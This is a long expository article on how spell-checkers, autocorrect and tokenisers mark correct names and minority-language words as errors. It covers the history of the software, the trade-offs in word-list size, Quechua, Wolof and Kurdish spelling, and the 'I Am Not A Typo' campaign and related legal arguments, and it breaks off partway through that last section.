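# Software that treats unfamiliar words as errors: spell-checkers, tokenisers and speakers of minority languages

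## What happens when software meets a word it does not know?

A spell-checker looks for spelling mistakes in a text, usually by comparing each word with a stored set of correct words. Word processors, browsers, email programs and phone keyboards all include one. A spell-checker's word list consists of its stored words and any rules for building longer words from shorter ones. No word list is complete, because languages borrow words, coin new ones and change the forms of existing ones, and there are too many surnames to collect. A word missing from the list in use is called an unknown word, though it may be correct.

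How often this happens depends heavily on who is typing. An English word list covers most of what an English-speaking office writes. It does less well with a letter from someone called Wanjiru, and badly with one in Scots. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and now write and correct much of what people read, have a similar limit. Their tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces, can use only pieces from a fixed set.

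### From lookup to suggestion

*Development of a Spelling List* (McIlroy, 1995), which dates from 1982, describes in full how *spell*, an early spell-checker for the Unix operating system, worked. The program splits a document into words, removes duplicates and looks up each remaining word in a list of about 30,000 English words. If it finds no match, it strips off prefixes and suffixes and tries again, so the entry *parade* also covers *paraded*. A separate "stop list" blocks false derivations, because the program would otherwise accept *thier* as *thy* plus *-er*. The program prints any word that still has no match as a potential spelling error. Mitton (1996), in *Spellchecking by computer*, called dictionary lookup the most popular way of finding errors, and it remains the core of a basic spell-checker.

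The Unix program only printed its list. Other programs also suggest replacements, so they need to measure how close two words are. They usually use edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter additions, deletions or substitutions that turns one word into the other. Many programs also count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change. In *Spellcheckers*, Mitton gives the example of *yot*, which is one change from *pot*, two from *yoke* and three from *yacht*. A checker that ranks by edit distance alone therefore offers *pot* first, although a person who writes *yot* probably means *yacht*. The method works well on typing errors because most of them are small. According to Mitton, studies of very large text files found that 80 to 95 per cent of misspellings contained just one wrong, missing or extra letter, or one swap of neighbouring letters.

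The software does the same arithmetic whether or not the typed word is wrong. If a correct surname is missing from its word list, the software proposes the nearest words on the list as corrections.

### Marking, replacing, breaking up

A spell-checker marks an unknown word but leaves it in place, so the writer decides whether to change it. Autocorrect replaces the word without asking first. A tokeniser breaks it into pieces or loses it.

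Automatic replacement is much older than the smartphone. Gorin (1974) explained in *SPELL*, the manual for a spell-checker at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that once a user had corrected a word, the program would repeat the correction automatically and type out a notice each time. In the 1990s Microsoft added AutoCorrect to Word 6.0. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Microsoft's Office programs, recounts in Hardcore Software's *036. Fancy Wizard and Red Squiggles* that the feature used a list of common errors and their corrections, most famously *teh* to *the*. A list of known errors leaves most unknown words alone. Phone autocorrect commonly works from a list of accepted words instead and looks for the one the user meant to type, so it can replace an unlisted name while its owner is typing it. Sinofsky's team concluded that automatic corrections had to be right every time,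 because customers who saw a few bad ones felt that the feature was always wrong.

A tokeniser splits text into units called tokens, which a language model then processes. It can produce only the tokens in its vocabulary, so it usually splits an unfamiliar word into several shorter tokens. Some tokenisers instead replace the word with a placeholder, and the model never receives the word itself. Neither method checks spelling, and the person typing does not see the word marked as an error.

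Some of the earliest spelling-correction software also lost words. *A Program for Correcting Spelling Errors*, an early paper from the US National Security Agency with its author's name removed, describes a machine that left a blank space in its output for any word it could not match. This happened when a misspelling was too extreme, but also when a word was missing from the vocabulary, even if it had been typed correctly.

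### "Not on the list" and "misspelled"

A computer can establish with certainty that a word is missing from a list. Treating that word as misspelled, which implies that the writer made a mistake, also requires assuming that the list contains every word the writer could correctly have used. That assumption is false for names and for languages with small word lists.

From early on, people who build spell-checkers have treated words missing from a list as misspelled. According to the National Security Agency paper, a machine with a large enough vocabulary can "recognize as misspelled any word that is not in this list". Kukich's 1992 survey, *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, used the term "nonword error detection" for finding strings absent from a word list. The manual for Xerox PARC's *The Spelling Tool* first describes the tool as finding "the next misspelled word", then,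 a little further on, accurately describes it as finding words whose spellings "seem doubtful".

Microsoft Word begins to treat an unknown word as an error at an identifiable point in the program. Mogilevsky's *Method for background spell checking a word processing document*, a Microsoft patent, describes a component that looks up each word and returns a status code, such as "unknown word". When it returns that code, another part of Word records the word as an error and displays it with a red wavy line. The user therefore sees the word marked as an error, although the lookup found only that it was unknown.

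The same patent has a code called "foreign" for text in a language for which the computer has no dictionary. Word treats that text as correct and leaves it unmarked until a suitable dictionary is available. The designers had therefore provided for text that the software has no basis for judging, but only for stretches of text in another language. A single unlisted word in an English paragraph gets the red line. Users can add such a word to a custom dictionary, a private supplement to the word list. Word then re-checks every word marked as misspelled in the open documents because, in the patent's phrase, some "may have become correctly spelled words", although their spelling has not changed. Microsoft's help page *Add or edit words in a spell check dictionary* still describes these words as ones that the checker "flags as misspelled".

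Linguists have no agreed definition of a misspelling, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. Sociolinguists prefer to speak of spelling variation, since people may depart from a standard spelling on purpose, to represent a regional dialect or to show that they belong to a group. On that view, the word "misspelling" carries a prejudice against the writer. Whether this argument about the label is right doesn't depend on how many words a given checker gets wrong.

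### Counting the checker's mistakes

Suppose someone in Nairobi types this ten-word sentence into a program with an English word list:

*Wanjiru and Achieng cooked ugali for there frends last nigt.*

The checker's word list lacks the names *Wanjiru* and *Achieng* and the word *ugali*, a maize porridge. The checker marks all three as errors although they are correct, and these are called false alarms. It also marks *frends* and *nigt*, which are real errors. It does not mark *there*, written in place of *their*, because *there* is on the list. This is a missed error. Precision is the share of marked words that really are errors, here two out of five, or 40 per cent.

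If the writer fixes *frends* and *nigt* and runs the checker again, three marks remain and all are false alarms. Precision has fallen to zero although the program has not changed, because the figure also depends on the writer. A careful speller with an unlisted name sees almost nothing but false alarms. McIlroy's figures from Bell Laboratories show the same decline. An average run of *spell* reported about 15 unknown words. On the first check of a document, about half were typically real errors, but people kept resubmitting corrected documents, and over all runs only about 10 per cent of the reported words were real misspellings. The program was still popular, as its users had asked for a list of suspect words and treated it as one.

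A longer word list cuts false alarms but lets more errors through. Mitton's example is *wether*, a castrated ram: a checker with that word on its list will pass *the wether was glorious*. Removing rare words would catch more of these errors, but Damerau and Mays found in 1989 that an uncommon word is far more likely to be correct than a slip for another word, and Mitton concluded that, a few troublesome words aside, bigger lists are better. He also worried more about missed errors than false alarms, since a writer can ignore false alarms "in moderation". That is reasonable for someone who sees two or three in a document, but much less so for someone who sees one in every line.

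### How the underline came about

Some early spell-checkers worked without a full dictionary. In a history of spell-checking kept in the LLVM software project's files, Les Earnest recalled a checker inside a program for receiving Morse code that used a table of English two-letter sequences. In 1975 Morris and Cherry built a checker that scored each word by how unusual its three-letter sequences were compared with the rest of the same text. It missed many ordinary misspellings, but it needed no word list, and Mitton notes that it would work as well on French or Greek as on English.

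Word lists became the standard way to check spelling. Gorin wrote the first version of SPELL in 1971, according to XEmacs' *Where it came from*, and his program showed the user each unrecognised word and waited for them to accept it, add it to the dictionary or replace it. Similarly, in early versions of Word, the user started the check, waited, and then dealt with the words one at a time.

In Microsoft's *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles* (2026), Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows developer, credits the change to his colleague Tony Krueger, who he says made the checker run without interrupting other work and draw a red squiggle under a doubtful word at once. But the lead developer of Word 95 writes, in a comment on Sinofsky's history at Hardcore Software, that he conceived background checking and coded it himself, while others chose the wavy line. The spelling patent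 names Mogilevsky, and Krueger and Fein are named on a sister patent for grammar, *Method and system for background grammar checking an electronic document*. The feature looks like the work of a team, and Krueger is one of several people who could fairly claim a part.

In the patent's method, Word checks six words whenever the typist pauses, then looks for other tasks. It starts with the text around the cursor, then moves on to the rest of the visible page and the rest of the document. It skips the word being typed so as not to mark it as an error before it is finished.

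False alarms now appeared without the writer asking for a check, and they stayed on the page. Sinofsky remembers people writing to Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, because Word had underlined their names. A family called Phenis objected to the underline and even more to the suggested correction, which Microsoft removed in its next update. Custom dictionaries only partly helped, because an added name was saved on one computer. When the document was emailed, the recipient's copy of Word could underline the name again. The team added an easy way to ignore a mark and made Word wait until someone edited the document before marking words.

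### Who types the unknown words

Speakers of minority and Indigenous languages type many words that a spell-checker does not know, if a checker for their language exists at all. *RUMLEM* (2026) describes a lemmatiser for Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, which uses a dictionary to trace each word form back to its entry. It recognises between 77 and 84 per cent of the words in real texts, depending on the variety of Romansh. Some 25,000 of the words it fails to recognise appear to be Romansh words that the dictionary does not yet include. A spell-checker with the same coverage would mark roughly one word in five as an error, and many of these would be false alarms.

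A non-dominant language has less official, commercial or social standing than the language the software was built around, but it may have many speakers. Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, and Wolof each have millions. Most people in Senegal can speak Wolof, although French has long been the language of the country's schools and offices. Yet a 2016 project on Wolof spell-checking ended without a working program, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) dates the first proper Wolof spell-checker to 2023.

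Spell-checkers' word lists can reject dialect words and regional spellings even within a dominant language. McIlroy accepted only one spelling of each word, so that his program would not approve a mixture of conventions within one document. His rules favoured *traveled* over *travelled*, so the program marked the British spelling as an error.

Word's "foreign" code protects a passage that the software has identified as another language. But when people mix languages, the software can easily treat a Spanish noun or a Yoruba greeting in an English sentence as English that is missing from its dictionary.

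A spell-checker can also put a red line under the name of someone writing faultless English if the name comes from a language other than the software's. McIlroy took his surnames from a telephone directory of a million names and kept the 1,000 most common. His list included *Johnson* but not *Jonson*, and it left out nearly every surname that was rare in the directory, however common it might be in Lagos or Hanoi.

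## Why are words from smaller languages missing?

Makers of word lists often stop early, as McIlroy did with his surnames, partly because a longer list catches fewer typing errors. But even a list of every available word would have gaps. Some languages have more word forms than any list can hold, programs often check a text against the list for another language, and people in many communities do not agree on how to spell words.

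### Why list-makers stop early

In *A note on undetected typing errors* (1986), Peterson estimated how many typing errors a spell-checker misses because they produce another word on its list. He applied every possible single-letter slip to each word on a list of 350,000 and found that about half a per cent of the results were other words on the list. The share is higher in actual typing because people type short words far more often, and a slip in *sat* easily produces *set* or *sit*, while a slip in *antirrhinum* produces no other word. By Peterson's estimates, which Kukich reports with word frequency taken into account, about 2 per cent of typing errors would go unnoticed with a small list, 10 per cent with 50,000 words and almost 16 per cent with 350,000. Peterson therefore recommended small lists, each suited to a particular topic.

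Damerau and Mays made the case for longer word lists in 1989, using more than 22 million words of real text. They lengthened a list from 50,000 words to 60,000, adding words in order of frequency. The longer list raised 1,348 fewer false alarms and missed 23 more errors, so it spared nearly sixty correct words for each additional error. Mitton makes a few exceptions, for rare words that look like common ones. *Calender*, a machine for smoothing cloth or paper, occurs fourteen times in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and all fourteen are misspellings of *calendar*.

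The argument for longer word lists supports adding words from smaller languages less than it seems to. Damerau and Mays added the next most frequent words in their own texts, and a Wolof noun or a Kikuyu surname would rank very low in any list made from English text, however common it is in Dakar or Nairobi. Yet Peterson's worry that added words hide errors hardly applies to most of these words. No common English word is one slip away from *Wanjiru*, so adding the name would hide almost no errors. A short name such as the Vietnamese *Thi* is a harder case because it is one letter from *the*, so adding it could hide a misspelling of that word.

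Printed dictionaries also leave out many words. Kukich reports that Walker and Amsler compared a Merriam-Webster dictionary with eight million words from the *New York Times* news wire and found that almost two-thirds of the different words in the newspaper text were not in the dictionary. In a sample of the missing words, a quarter were proper nouns, a quarter were inflected forms and only one in twelve was a misspelling.

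Anyone who builds a word list today still has to decide how many words to include. In *Coverage Governs Accuracy*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for Manchu, the language of China's Qing dynasty. Their program reads images of single words from historical documents. If it can choose only from a word list, it misreads every word missing from the list, but each word added is another possible wrong answer when it reads other words.

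Manchu builds words by adding suffixes to a root: *ara-* means "write", *araha* "wrote" and *arahangge* "that which was written". The researchers began with a dictionary of 29,024 entries. They paired all 2,879 roots from their training data with all 181 suffix chains, which gave about 510,000 candidate words, and ranked these by how often their parts occurred. They added the top 250,000 to the dictionary, a number they chose by testing on a separate set of images. The table gives the percentage of test images that the program then read correctly.

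| Word list | All images | Root in training data, word not | Root not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary alone | 82.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Dictionary and 250,000 generated words | 84.2 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| Dictionary and all generated words | 81.5 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Dictionary alone, with a way out | 85.5 | 89.0 | 86.1 |

Adding every candidate made the program worse than adding none. The drop came on words whose roots were absent from the training data. The dictionary already covered nearly all of those images, so the generated words only added chances for error. The best overall result came from using the short list but letting the program keep its own letter-by-letter reading when that fitted the image much better than any listed word. Yu and colleagues studied one language, and reading an image differs from checking typed text. A spell-checker with too many generated words would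 miss errors rather than misread words.

### More forms than a list can hold

A word list can include every form of an English verb, because there are only four or five, but a Finnish word can have thousands. Writers of German, Finnish or Hungarian also join words into new ones as they need them. *Küchentischlampe*, for the lamp on the kitchen table, is correct German even if nobody has written it before.

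Rules for endings let a spell-checker accept some forms that its word list leaves out. Hunspell, a free spell-checker that many other programs use, needs two files for each language. One lists words, some with codes after a slash, and the other defines what each code allows. An English entry might read *walk/DG*, where D permits *-ed* and G permits *-ing*, so one line covers three forms. Hunspell also has options for particular languages, including syllable-counting rules for Hungarian compounds.

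Like McIlroy's, such rules also accept some wrongly formed words. In Mitton's example, rules that accept *unplaceable*, a correct word that may not be in any dictionary, also accept *undoubt*. Some languages also chain so many endings that a simple table of codes becomes unwieldy. Quechua has more than 130 suffixes, and one word can carry several.

Finite-state morphology deals with these chains by storing roots and endings as a network. The network is a set of points joined by arrows, and each arrow carries a letter. A word is acceptable if a program can follow its letters from the starting point to a point where a word may end. Rios and Castro Mamani (2014), in *Morphological Disambiguation and Text Normalization for Southern Quechua Varieties*, built a network of this kind. One of the words it analyses is *papanchikta*, "our potatoes" as the object of a verb, as in "the thief will take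 all our potatoes". The program handles it like this:

1. It follows the letters *p-a-p-a* and reaches the end of a noun root, "potato".
2. From that point arrows lead to the endings that a noun may take. The program follows *-nchik*, "our".
3. After a possessive ending, the network allows a case ending. The program follows *-ta*, which marks the object.
4. The letters have run out at a point where a word may end, so the program accepts *papanchikta*.

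It would reject *papatanchik*, which has the same parts in the wrong order, because no arrow leads from *-ta* to *-nchik*.

The network stays small because all noun roots share the same stored endings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language has 1,000 noun roots, seven possessive endings and eleven case endings, and that a writer may leave off either or both kinds of ending. The nouns then have 1,000 × 8 × 12 = 96,000 correct forms, and the network can accept them all by storing only 1,018 pieces.

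Generating words still depends on having their roots. In the Manchu study, the generated words covered 97 per cent of the different test words whose roots occurred in the training data, but only 20 per cent of those with new roots. Wrong combinations can also get through. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* warns that in Wolof, which also joins several grammatical elements into one word, a wrong suffix can produce a form that looks legitimate. Writing the network also takes linguists who know the language well, and only a few groups do this work for small languages.

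### The wrong language's list

A spell-checker can mark a correct word as an error, even when the word is on the list for its own language, because the program is using the list for another language. Some programs guess the language from the text, which is difficult when the text is short, such as a fragment of a text message. *Research on spellers in ACL Anthology* is a collection of abstracts from GiellaLT, a project that builds tools for minority languages. It includes a study in which researchers rebuilt a language identifier designed by Apple. The identifier did better than the open-source alternatives, and its mistakes came from confusing related languages.

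When language identifiers make mistakes, they tend to favour the larger language. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk, and *FastSpell* (2024) reports that identifiers often take Nynorsk for Bokmål. The paper describes a program that gives a second opinion by checking the text against Hunspell dictionaries for similar languages. It works only for languages that have a dictionary, and its developers list the missing dictionaries as future work. In Senegal, Wolof is the only national language that software can identify reliably.

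Some languages have no word list to choose. Kurdish dialects had no spell-checkers when researchers built a trial one for Sorani, or Central Kurdish, from school textbooks. Writers without a list can turn checking off or put up with red lines under nearly everything. A few words will pass by accident. An English checker won't flag the Wolof word *tànk* ("foot") if it is typed without the accent, because *tank* is an English word.

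Choosing one language for a whole text also fails when the writer uses two. Rios and Castro Mamani tested their software on the life story of Gregorio Condori Mamani, a native speaker of Quechua, in which almost every sentence has a word with a Spanish root. The Quechua network recognised 73 per cent of the words, and adding Spanish roots brought in another 22 per cent. A Spanish word list alone would not have been enough, because speakers put Quechua endings on Spanish roots. *Derechus* can be the Spanish plural "rights" in a Quechua spelling, or the word for "right" followed by the Quechua suffix *-s*, which shows that the speaker is reporting what others say. Neither language's dictionary lists the word in this second sense.

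Wolof speakers in the cities mix in French. *Automatic Spell Checker and Correction for Under-represented Spoken Languages* (Cissé and Sadat, 2023) describes a Wolof checker that removes foreign words before looking anything up. This keeps the checker from marking French words as errors, but only if it can tell which words are French.

### Several correct spellings

A word list depends on each word having a correct spelling. The dialects of Germany's Saarland have no standard spelling, and people write words as they hear them. *Saar-Voice* (2026), which describes a collection of recordings and texts in the dialect, gives five spellings of the verb in *es gebbd*, "there is": *gebbd*, *gebd*, *gäbd*, *gebbt* and *gäbt*. Even one writer may spell the same word in different ways. Someone making a list could include all five spellings, which would let more mistakes go unnoticed, or choose one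 and mark the other four as errors.

Wolof has an official spelling, but few of its writers learned it. According to *Beqi* (2023), a paper on a Wolof spelling corrector, a presidential decree defines the alphabet, while French replaced Wolof in schools. A bilingual programme now covers 7,325 of Senegal's 11,181 elementary schools, but adults who went to school in French still tend to spell Wolof with French letter combinations. They write *deuk* for *dëkk* (village), *niaar* for *ñaar* (two) and *thiossane* for *cosaan* (tradition).

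Wolof misspellings are often far from the official spellings. Cissé and Sadat collected 1,995 of the most common ones from social media, news sites and religious sites. Only a fifth were one letter change away from the official form, and more than a third were four or more changes away. English misspellings, by contrast, mostly contain a single error. A checker that suggests the nearest word on its list will therefore often give a Wolof writer the wrong one. Cissé and Sadat added a step that first converts French letter combinations into Wolof letters.

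A Wolof spell-checker's developers report that it judged 98 per cent of words correctly, but they compiled the test set themselves, and it held almost twice as many misspellings as correct words. The checker's word list has 1,410 entries, about a twentieth of the number in McIlroy's English list, so it would mark a great many correct words as errors in ordinary Wolof writing.

Quechua has the opposite difficulty, because it has several standards. Adelaar explains in *The Andean Three-Vowel System* that the language inherited three vowels and that contact with Spanish has contributed to a five-vowel system. The Academia Mayor de la Lengua Quechua in Cuzco writes *qelqa*, while the unified Southern Quechua spelling is *qillqa*. Peru's education ministry has set an official standard, but disagreement continues.

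The University of Zurich's *Spell Checker* for Quechua follows the unified spelling, though its page includes the caveat that no standard is beyond all doubt. It allows only the vowels *a*, *i* and *u*, so it changes *qollqe* to *qullqi*. It also changes *pukllanchis* to *pukllanchik*, although the endings differ partly by dialect. The developers needed some standard to check against, and a unified spelling lets people from different regions share the same texts. But someone who has carefully learned the Academy's spelling will see their words marked as errors, and adding vocabulary won't help while the checker accepts only one standard. The university also offers a tool that converts other spellings to the unified one without presenting them as mistakes.

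Official spelling rules can also be hard to follow. Zamboanga Chavacano, a creole with over 400,000 native speakers in the Philippines, has had an approved spelling since 2014. According to an abstract in GiellaLT's collection, the complexity of this spelling is a barrier to most speakers because it often follows a word's origin instead of its present pronunciation.

Once software adopts one of several spellings, that spelling can be hard to replace. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) records at least four ways of writing one Kurdish word for "use", differing only in their spacing. A translation program may produce the right word and still score lower in a test because the reference text spells it differently. To avoid this, the researchers converted the variants to one form, mostly on the advice of the Kurdish Academy of Language. In *Assessing the Reusability of Public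 Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Kurdish speech software, Asadpour argues that when several written standards coexist without institutional backing, the varieties that get technology first tend to keep their lead, because developers build and test later tools against what already exists.

### How autocorrect chooses a word

To work out what the writer meant, autocorrect compares probabilities. Tang, in *Autocorrect and Beyond*, describes the two parts of a phone keyboard that supply them. One uses the position of each tap to estimate which letter the finger was aiming at. The other is a language model, which estimates how likely each word is in the sentence. For each candidate word the keyboard multiplies two numbers, and it chooses the word with the highest product:

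P(intended word) × P(what was typed, given that word)

The first number, the prior, is the chance that someone wants to write this word. The second is the chance that a person who wanted it would have produced these taps. Mitton describes a program that worked this way in 1990. It used millions of words of typewritten text to estimate how often people make each kind of slip, such as leaving out a *t* after a *c*. It could then weigh *actress* against *across* as corrections for *acress*.

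Suppose a man called Savan types his name, and the keyboard's list includes *savant* but not *Savan*. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Prior | Chance of typing "Savan" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Savant* | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| *Savan*, not on the list | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| *Savan*, listed as a rare name | 0.00000001 | 0.95 | 0.0000000095 |

People who want *savant* leave off the *t* only once in a thousand times, so the evidence of the taps strongly favours *Savan*. But if the name has a prior of zero, multiplying it by that evidence still gives zero, and the keyboard replaces the name every time. If the prior is one in a hundred million, a hundredth of the prior for *savant*, the name's product is more than nine times higher than that of *savant*, and the keyboard leaves it alone. On these numbers, the keyboard would keep the name even if it were about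 950 times rarer than *savant*.

Tang attributes autocorrect's failures on uncommon names to their small priors, which lead it to replace them with more frequent words. This happens when the other word is very common. Suppose *will* has a prior of 0.002 and people drop one *l* once in a thousand times. The product is 0.000002, so autocorrect would change the Dutch name *Wil* to *will* unless *Wil* had a prior above roughly 0.0000021, twice that of *savant*. Adding *Wil* to the word list with a realistic prior would not prevent this, whereas *Savan* only needs to be on the list.

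A word from a smaller language can have a prior probability of zero for any of the reasons above. It may be a Quechua form that the keyboard's makers never generated, a Wolof word typed on a phone set to French, or an Academy spelling typed on a keyboard that has only the unified spelling.

The second number also depends on how careful the designers assume people are. Mitton describes an IBM experiment in which researchers set the expected error rate at various levels between 0.1 and 0.0001. At high rates, the program made many corrections, and many of them were wrong. At low rates, its corrections were nearly always right, but it left many misspellings alone. A low rate protects a rare word that is on the list, but not an unlisted word with a prior of zero, however accurately someone types it.

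## How many names are marked as wrong, and what redress is there?

The best-known attempt to count the names that software marks as errors is by I Am Not A Typo, a non-profit British campaign that began in March 2024 with an open letter to technology companies. Its members checked official lists of babies' names against Microsoft Word's English (UK) dictionary.

### Marked names and the children who have them

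The first test used Office for National Statistics data on babies born in England and Wales in 2021, and included every name that at least three babies shared. Word marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names as possible errors, according to Creative Moment's *'I Am Not A Typo' calls for tech giants to correct autocorrect*. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by 'harmful' autocorrect filters* reports that the campaign repeated the test on names from Northern Ireland. The campaign tested a newer list for England and Wales in 2025, and MadTech (2025) published its press release with the results.

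| Babies born in | Names tested | Names marked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2021 | 13,532 | 5,492 | 41% |
| Northern Ireland, 2022 | 3,367 | 1,430 | 42% |
| England and Wales, 2023 | 12,072 | 5,157 | 43% |

Word marked a higher share of boys' names than girls' names as wrong, at 56 per cent against 36 per cent in Northern Ireland and 46 per cent against 39 per cent in the 2023 list.

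The campaign's favourite comparison is between the names Esmae and Nigel. From 2017 to 2021, parents in England and Wales named 2,328 girls Esmae and 36 boys Nigel, yet Word underlined Esmae and accepted Nigel. The comparison is a little unfair, because most people who write letters and reports are writing about adults, and many British adults are called Nigel. A word list that suits the adult population will lag behind a register of births, so some of the marked names are just new.

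Names appear to be marked as wrong for more than one reason. The press release lists the ten most common marked names for each sex in 2023. About half of the twenty, including *Ayzal*, *Anabia*, *Zayaan* and *Izhaan*, are names that Muslim and South Asian families often choose. *Fiadh* is Irish, *Macsen* Welsh and *Nikodem* Polish. But *Teddie*, *Finnley* and *Iyla* look like new spellings of names that Word has long accepted, and the children given them may well come from families that have spoken English for centuries.

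The Northern Ireland test used Irish names without the síneadh fada, the accent that Irish places over long vowels, because official British lists leave it out. The campaign tested *Oisin* and *Aine*, though many families write *Oisín* and *Áine*. Word marked both unaccented forms as errors.

All these percentages count distinct names. *Ottilie*, the most common marked name of 2023, was given to 662 babies, and a name at the bottom of the list to three, but each counts once. Nearly all very common names are on Word's list, so the share of children with a marked name must be well below 43 per cent.

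The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many babies have a marked name. The twenty names in the press release belong to 3,119 babies, and the other 5,137 marked names belong to at least three babies each. That makes at least 18,500 babies, or 3 per cent of the roughly 591,000 births in England and Wales that year. The true figure is higher, because many of those names belong to more than three babies. The tenth girls' name on the list belongs to 94 babies and the tenth boys' name to 106. If the counts then fall as name frequencies usually do, quickly at first and then slowly among the rare names, roughly 36,000 to 40,000 babies have a marked name, or 6 to 7 per cent of births.

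A smaller test gave a similar result. Cambrian News reported that Word had marked 13 of 200 common Welsh names as wrong, seven of the 100 most common for girls and six of the 100 most common for boys.

One child in fifteen is still a lot of children, and the estimate excludes babies whose names only one or two families chose that year. Those names are probably the least likely to be in Word's dictionary. The estimate also ignores surnames, so a girl called Sarah Wanjiru would count as unaffected.

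When the campaign published its 2025 results, its spokesman, Cathal Wogan, said that the number of "typos" was "creeping up". The number had fallen by 335, though the share had risen by two percentage points. Because the two lists contain different names, neither change shows whether Word's dictionary had got worse. The dictionary had changed, since Word now accepted *Dua*, *Keir* and *Rishi*, the first names of a pop star and two prime ministers. Wogan asked whether technology companies were "favouring the famous over the numerous". Word may also have accepted *Esmae* by then. Parents had been choosing it about 465 times a year, but it is not among the ten most common marked girls' names of 2023, when 94 babies were enough for tenth place.

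### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft declined to comment on the campaign when the news agency dpa asked in 2024, according to The Star's *I Am Not A Typo*. It was already adding names through separate work with Elimin8Hate, a group that opposes anti-Asian racism, which had asked the public for Asian names that software often marks as typos. In November that year Swapnaa Jayaraman, a product manager for Office, wrote in *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action* (2024) that Microsoft's spell-checker already recognised three in four of the names on the resulting list, and that the company had added the rest. The people who suggested names it already recognised may have been remembering older versions of Word, or other companies' products.

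Microsoft must have made the larger change, or at least announced it, between May and December 2025. The campaign complained in its press release of 7 May that the technology companies had ignored it for a year, and Cambrian News, reporting Microsoft's update, said the campaign, which began in 2024, had launched "last year".

Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that Microsoft added hundreds of missing names to its English dictionary, using the official birth data as a guide, improved the "pattern-matching logic" that detects likely names missing from that data, and made its products treat names more consistently across platforms. The campaign then repeated its test on the latest official list and found that Microsoft's applications marked only 2 per cent of the names as errors.

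Pattern-matching probably accounts for most of this improvement. Word now marks 2 per cent of the roughly 12,000 names on the list, or around 240, down from about 5,000. Microsoft added only hundreds of names to its dictionary, so unless "hundreds" is a serious understatement, Word must now be accepting thousands of names that are not on any of its lists, because they look like names.

Adding names to the list one by one could never have done this, and the change should help with some names that no register of British births contains. It may also let more errors through. A pattern loose enough to accept an unfamiliar name like *Zaviyar* might also accept *Elizabteh*. The campaign counted only false alarms, so its 2 per cent figure doesn't measure how many misspelled names Word now misses. For the people whose names Word used to underline, some extra missed errors are probably acceptable,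 but it would be better to know how many there are.

The retest was also easy, because Microsoft used official baby names to guide its changes and the campaign tested the result on official baby names. Surnames would be a harder test, as would the first names of adults who moved to Britain from Eritrea or Vietnam. The update applied to Microsoft's English dictionary and its desktop applications, so it does not help with an Irish name in a German document. Wogan has pointed out that German dictionaries have similar trouble with Turkish, Ukrainian and Syrian names.

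It also does not affect phones that run other companies' keyboards. The campaign names Gmail, WhatsApp and iMessage as places where autocorrect changes people's names, and after Microsoft's update Wogan said that many platforms were "still short of par". The campaign published a count for Microsoft's products but does not appear to have published one for Apple's or Google's. Its complaint about them rests mainly on people's accounts of what their phones do.

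### A survey with the same percentage

The number 41 appears again in the campaign's publicity with another meaning. For its 2025 launch the campaign commissioned a survey from Censuswide, a polling company, and found that 41 per cent of UK adults had experienced autocorrect changing their name or software marking it as incorrect. The press release converts this into 22.6 million people. It has no connection with the 41 per cent of distinct baby names that Word marked in 2024. (By coincidence, 41 per cent also agreed that technology companies should update their dictionaries of names.)

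The survey figure is about six times the estimated share of babies with marked first names, but the two need not conflict. The survey covered adults' whole experience on any device, so a single bad correction years ago was enough to count. It also included surnames and, presumably, cases in which someone mistyped an ordinary name and autocorrect turned it into the wrong word. The person who receives a message cannot always tell whether autocorrect or the sender got the name wrong. The journalist Dhruti Shah, who supports the campaign, told The Irish Times that her first name had become *Dirty* and *Dorito*, often because of autocorrect "or a rushed message".

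Among the 41 per cent of adults who had seen their name changed or marked, 61 per cent felt negatively about it, and one in ten, or about 4 per cent of all adults, called the technology racist. Among people aged 16 to 24, 62 per cent had had the experience. That fits the idea that word lists lag behind the names parents choose, but young people also type more on phones, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. A campaign paid for the survey, which asked only whether this had ever happened, so it is best read as evidence that the experience is common, not as a measure of how often software gets names wrong.

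### Testing American names

Before the campaign's count, the American law professor Rashmi Dyal-Chand, of Northeastern University, tested 92 names on a range of phones, tablets and computers for her law review article *Autocorrecting for Whiteness* (2021). Her own first name once came out as *sashimi* in the greeting of an email. She took the most popular names listed under an ethnicity other than white and non-Hispanic in the baby-name records of New York City, Georgia and Texas, and removed any that also appeared on the lists of popular white names.

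The worst results came on small touchscreens. Apple's iMessage on an iPhone 6s replaced *Ayaan* with *Susan* and *Amari* with *amazing*. The Notes application on an older iPad changed *Aarav* to *aardvark*, and WhatsApp on an Android phone changed *Jayla* to *Kayla*. Microsoft Word and Gmail only underlined names. Dyal-Chand found considerably more correction in Apple's products than in the others, though she warned that her tests were not a conclusive comparison of the companies. She uses "autocorrect" for everything from silent replacement to a red underline that leaves the word unchanged.

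She rightly calls the tests a proof of concept. She and her research assistants tried some common white names for comparison, but only enough, she writes, to justify more systematic research. They could not work out why the same phone replaced one name and only underlined another that seemed just as unfamiliar. They also found it hard to repeat a test, because newer devices learn a name after a user has typed it once or twice. To get clean results, they would have had to wipe the device each time.

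This learning helps people who type their own names every day. Dyal-Chand points out that it does not work the first few times someone types a name, so it doesn't help a recruiter writing to a new applicant. She argues that people avoid names they find difficult, and that software that makes some names harder to type gives them another reason to avoid the people who have them. She bases this argument on how people treat names that are hard to pronounce, and her tests don't measure it.

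### The American legal proposals

Dyal-Chand's case for legal action starts from the consumer complaint that people whose names autocorrect does not recognise pay the same price as everyone else for a product that works less well. If a manufacturer sold one group of customers cars with faulty cruise control, she writes, those customers could sue for breach of warranty, unfair trade practices or discrimination. Customers have sued car dealers for arranging credit on worse terms for people of colour.

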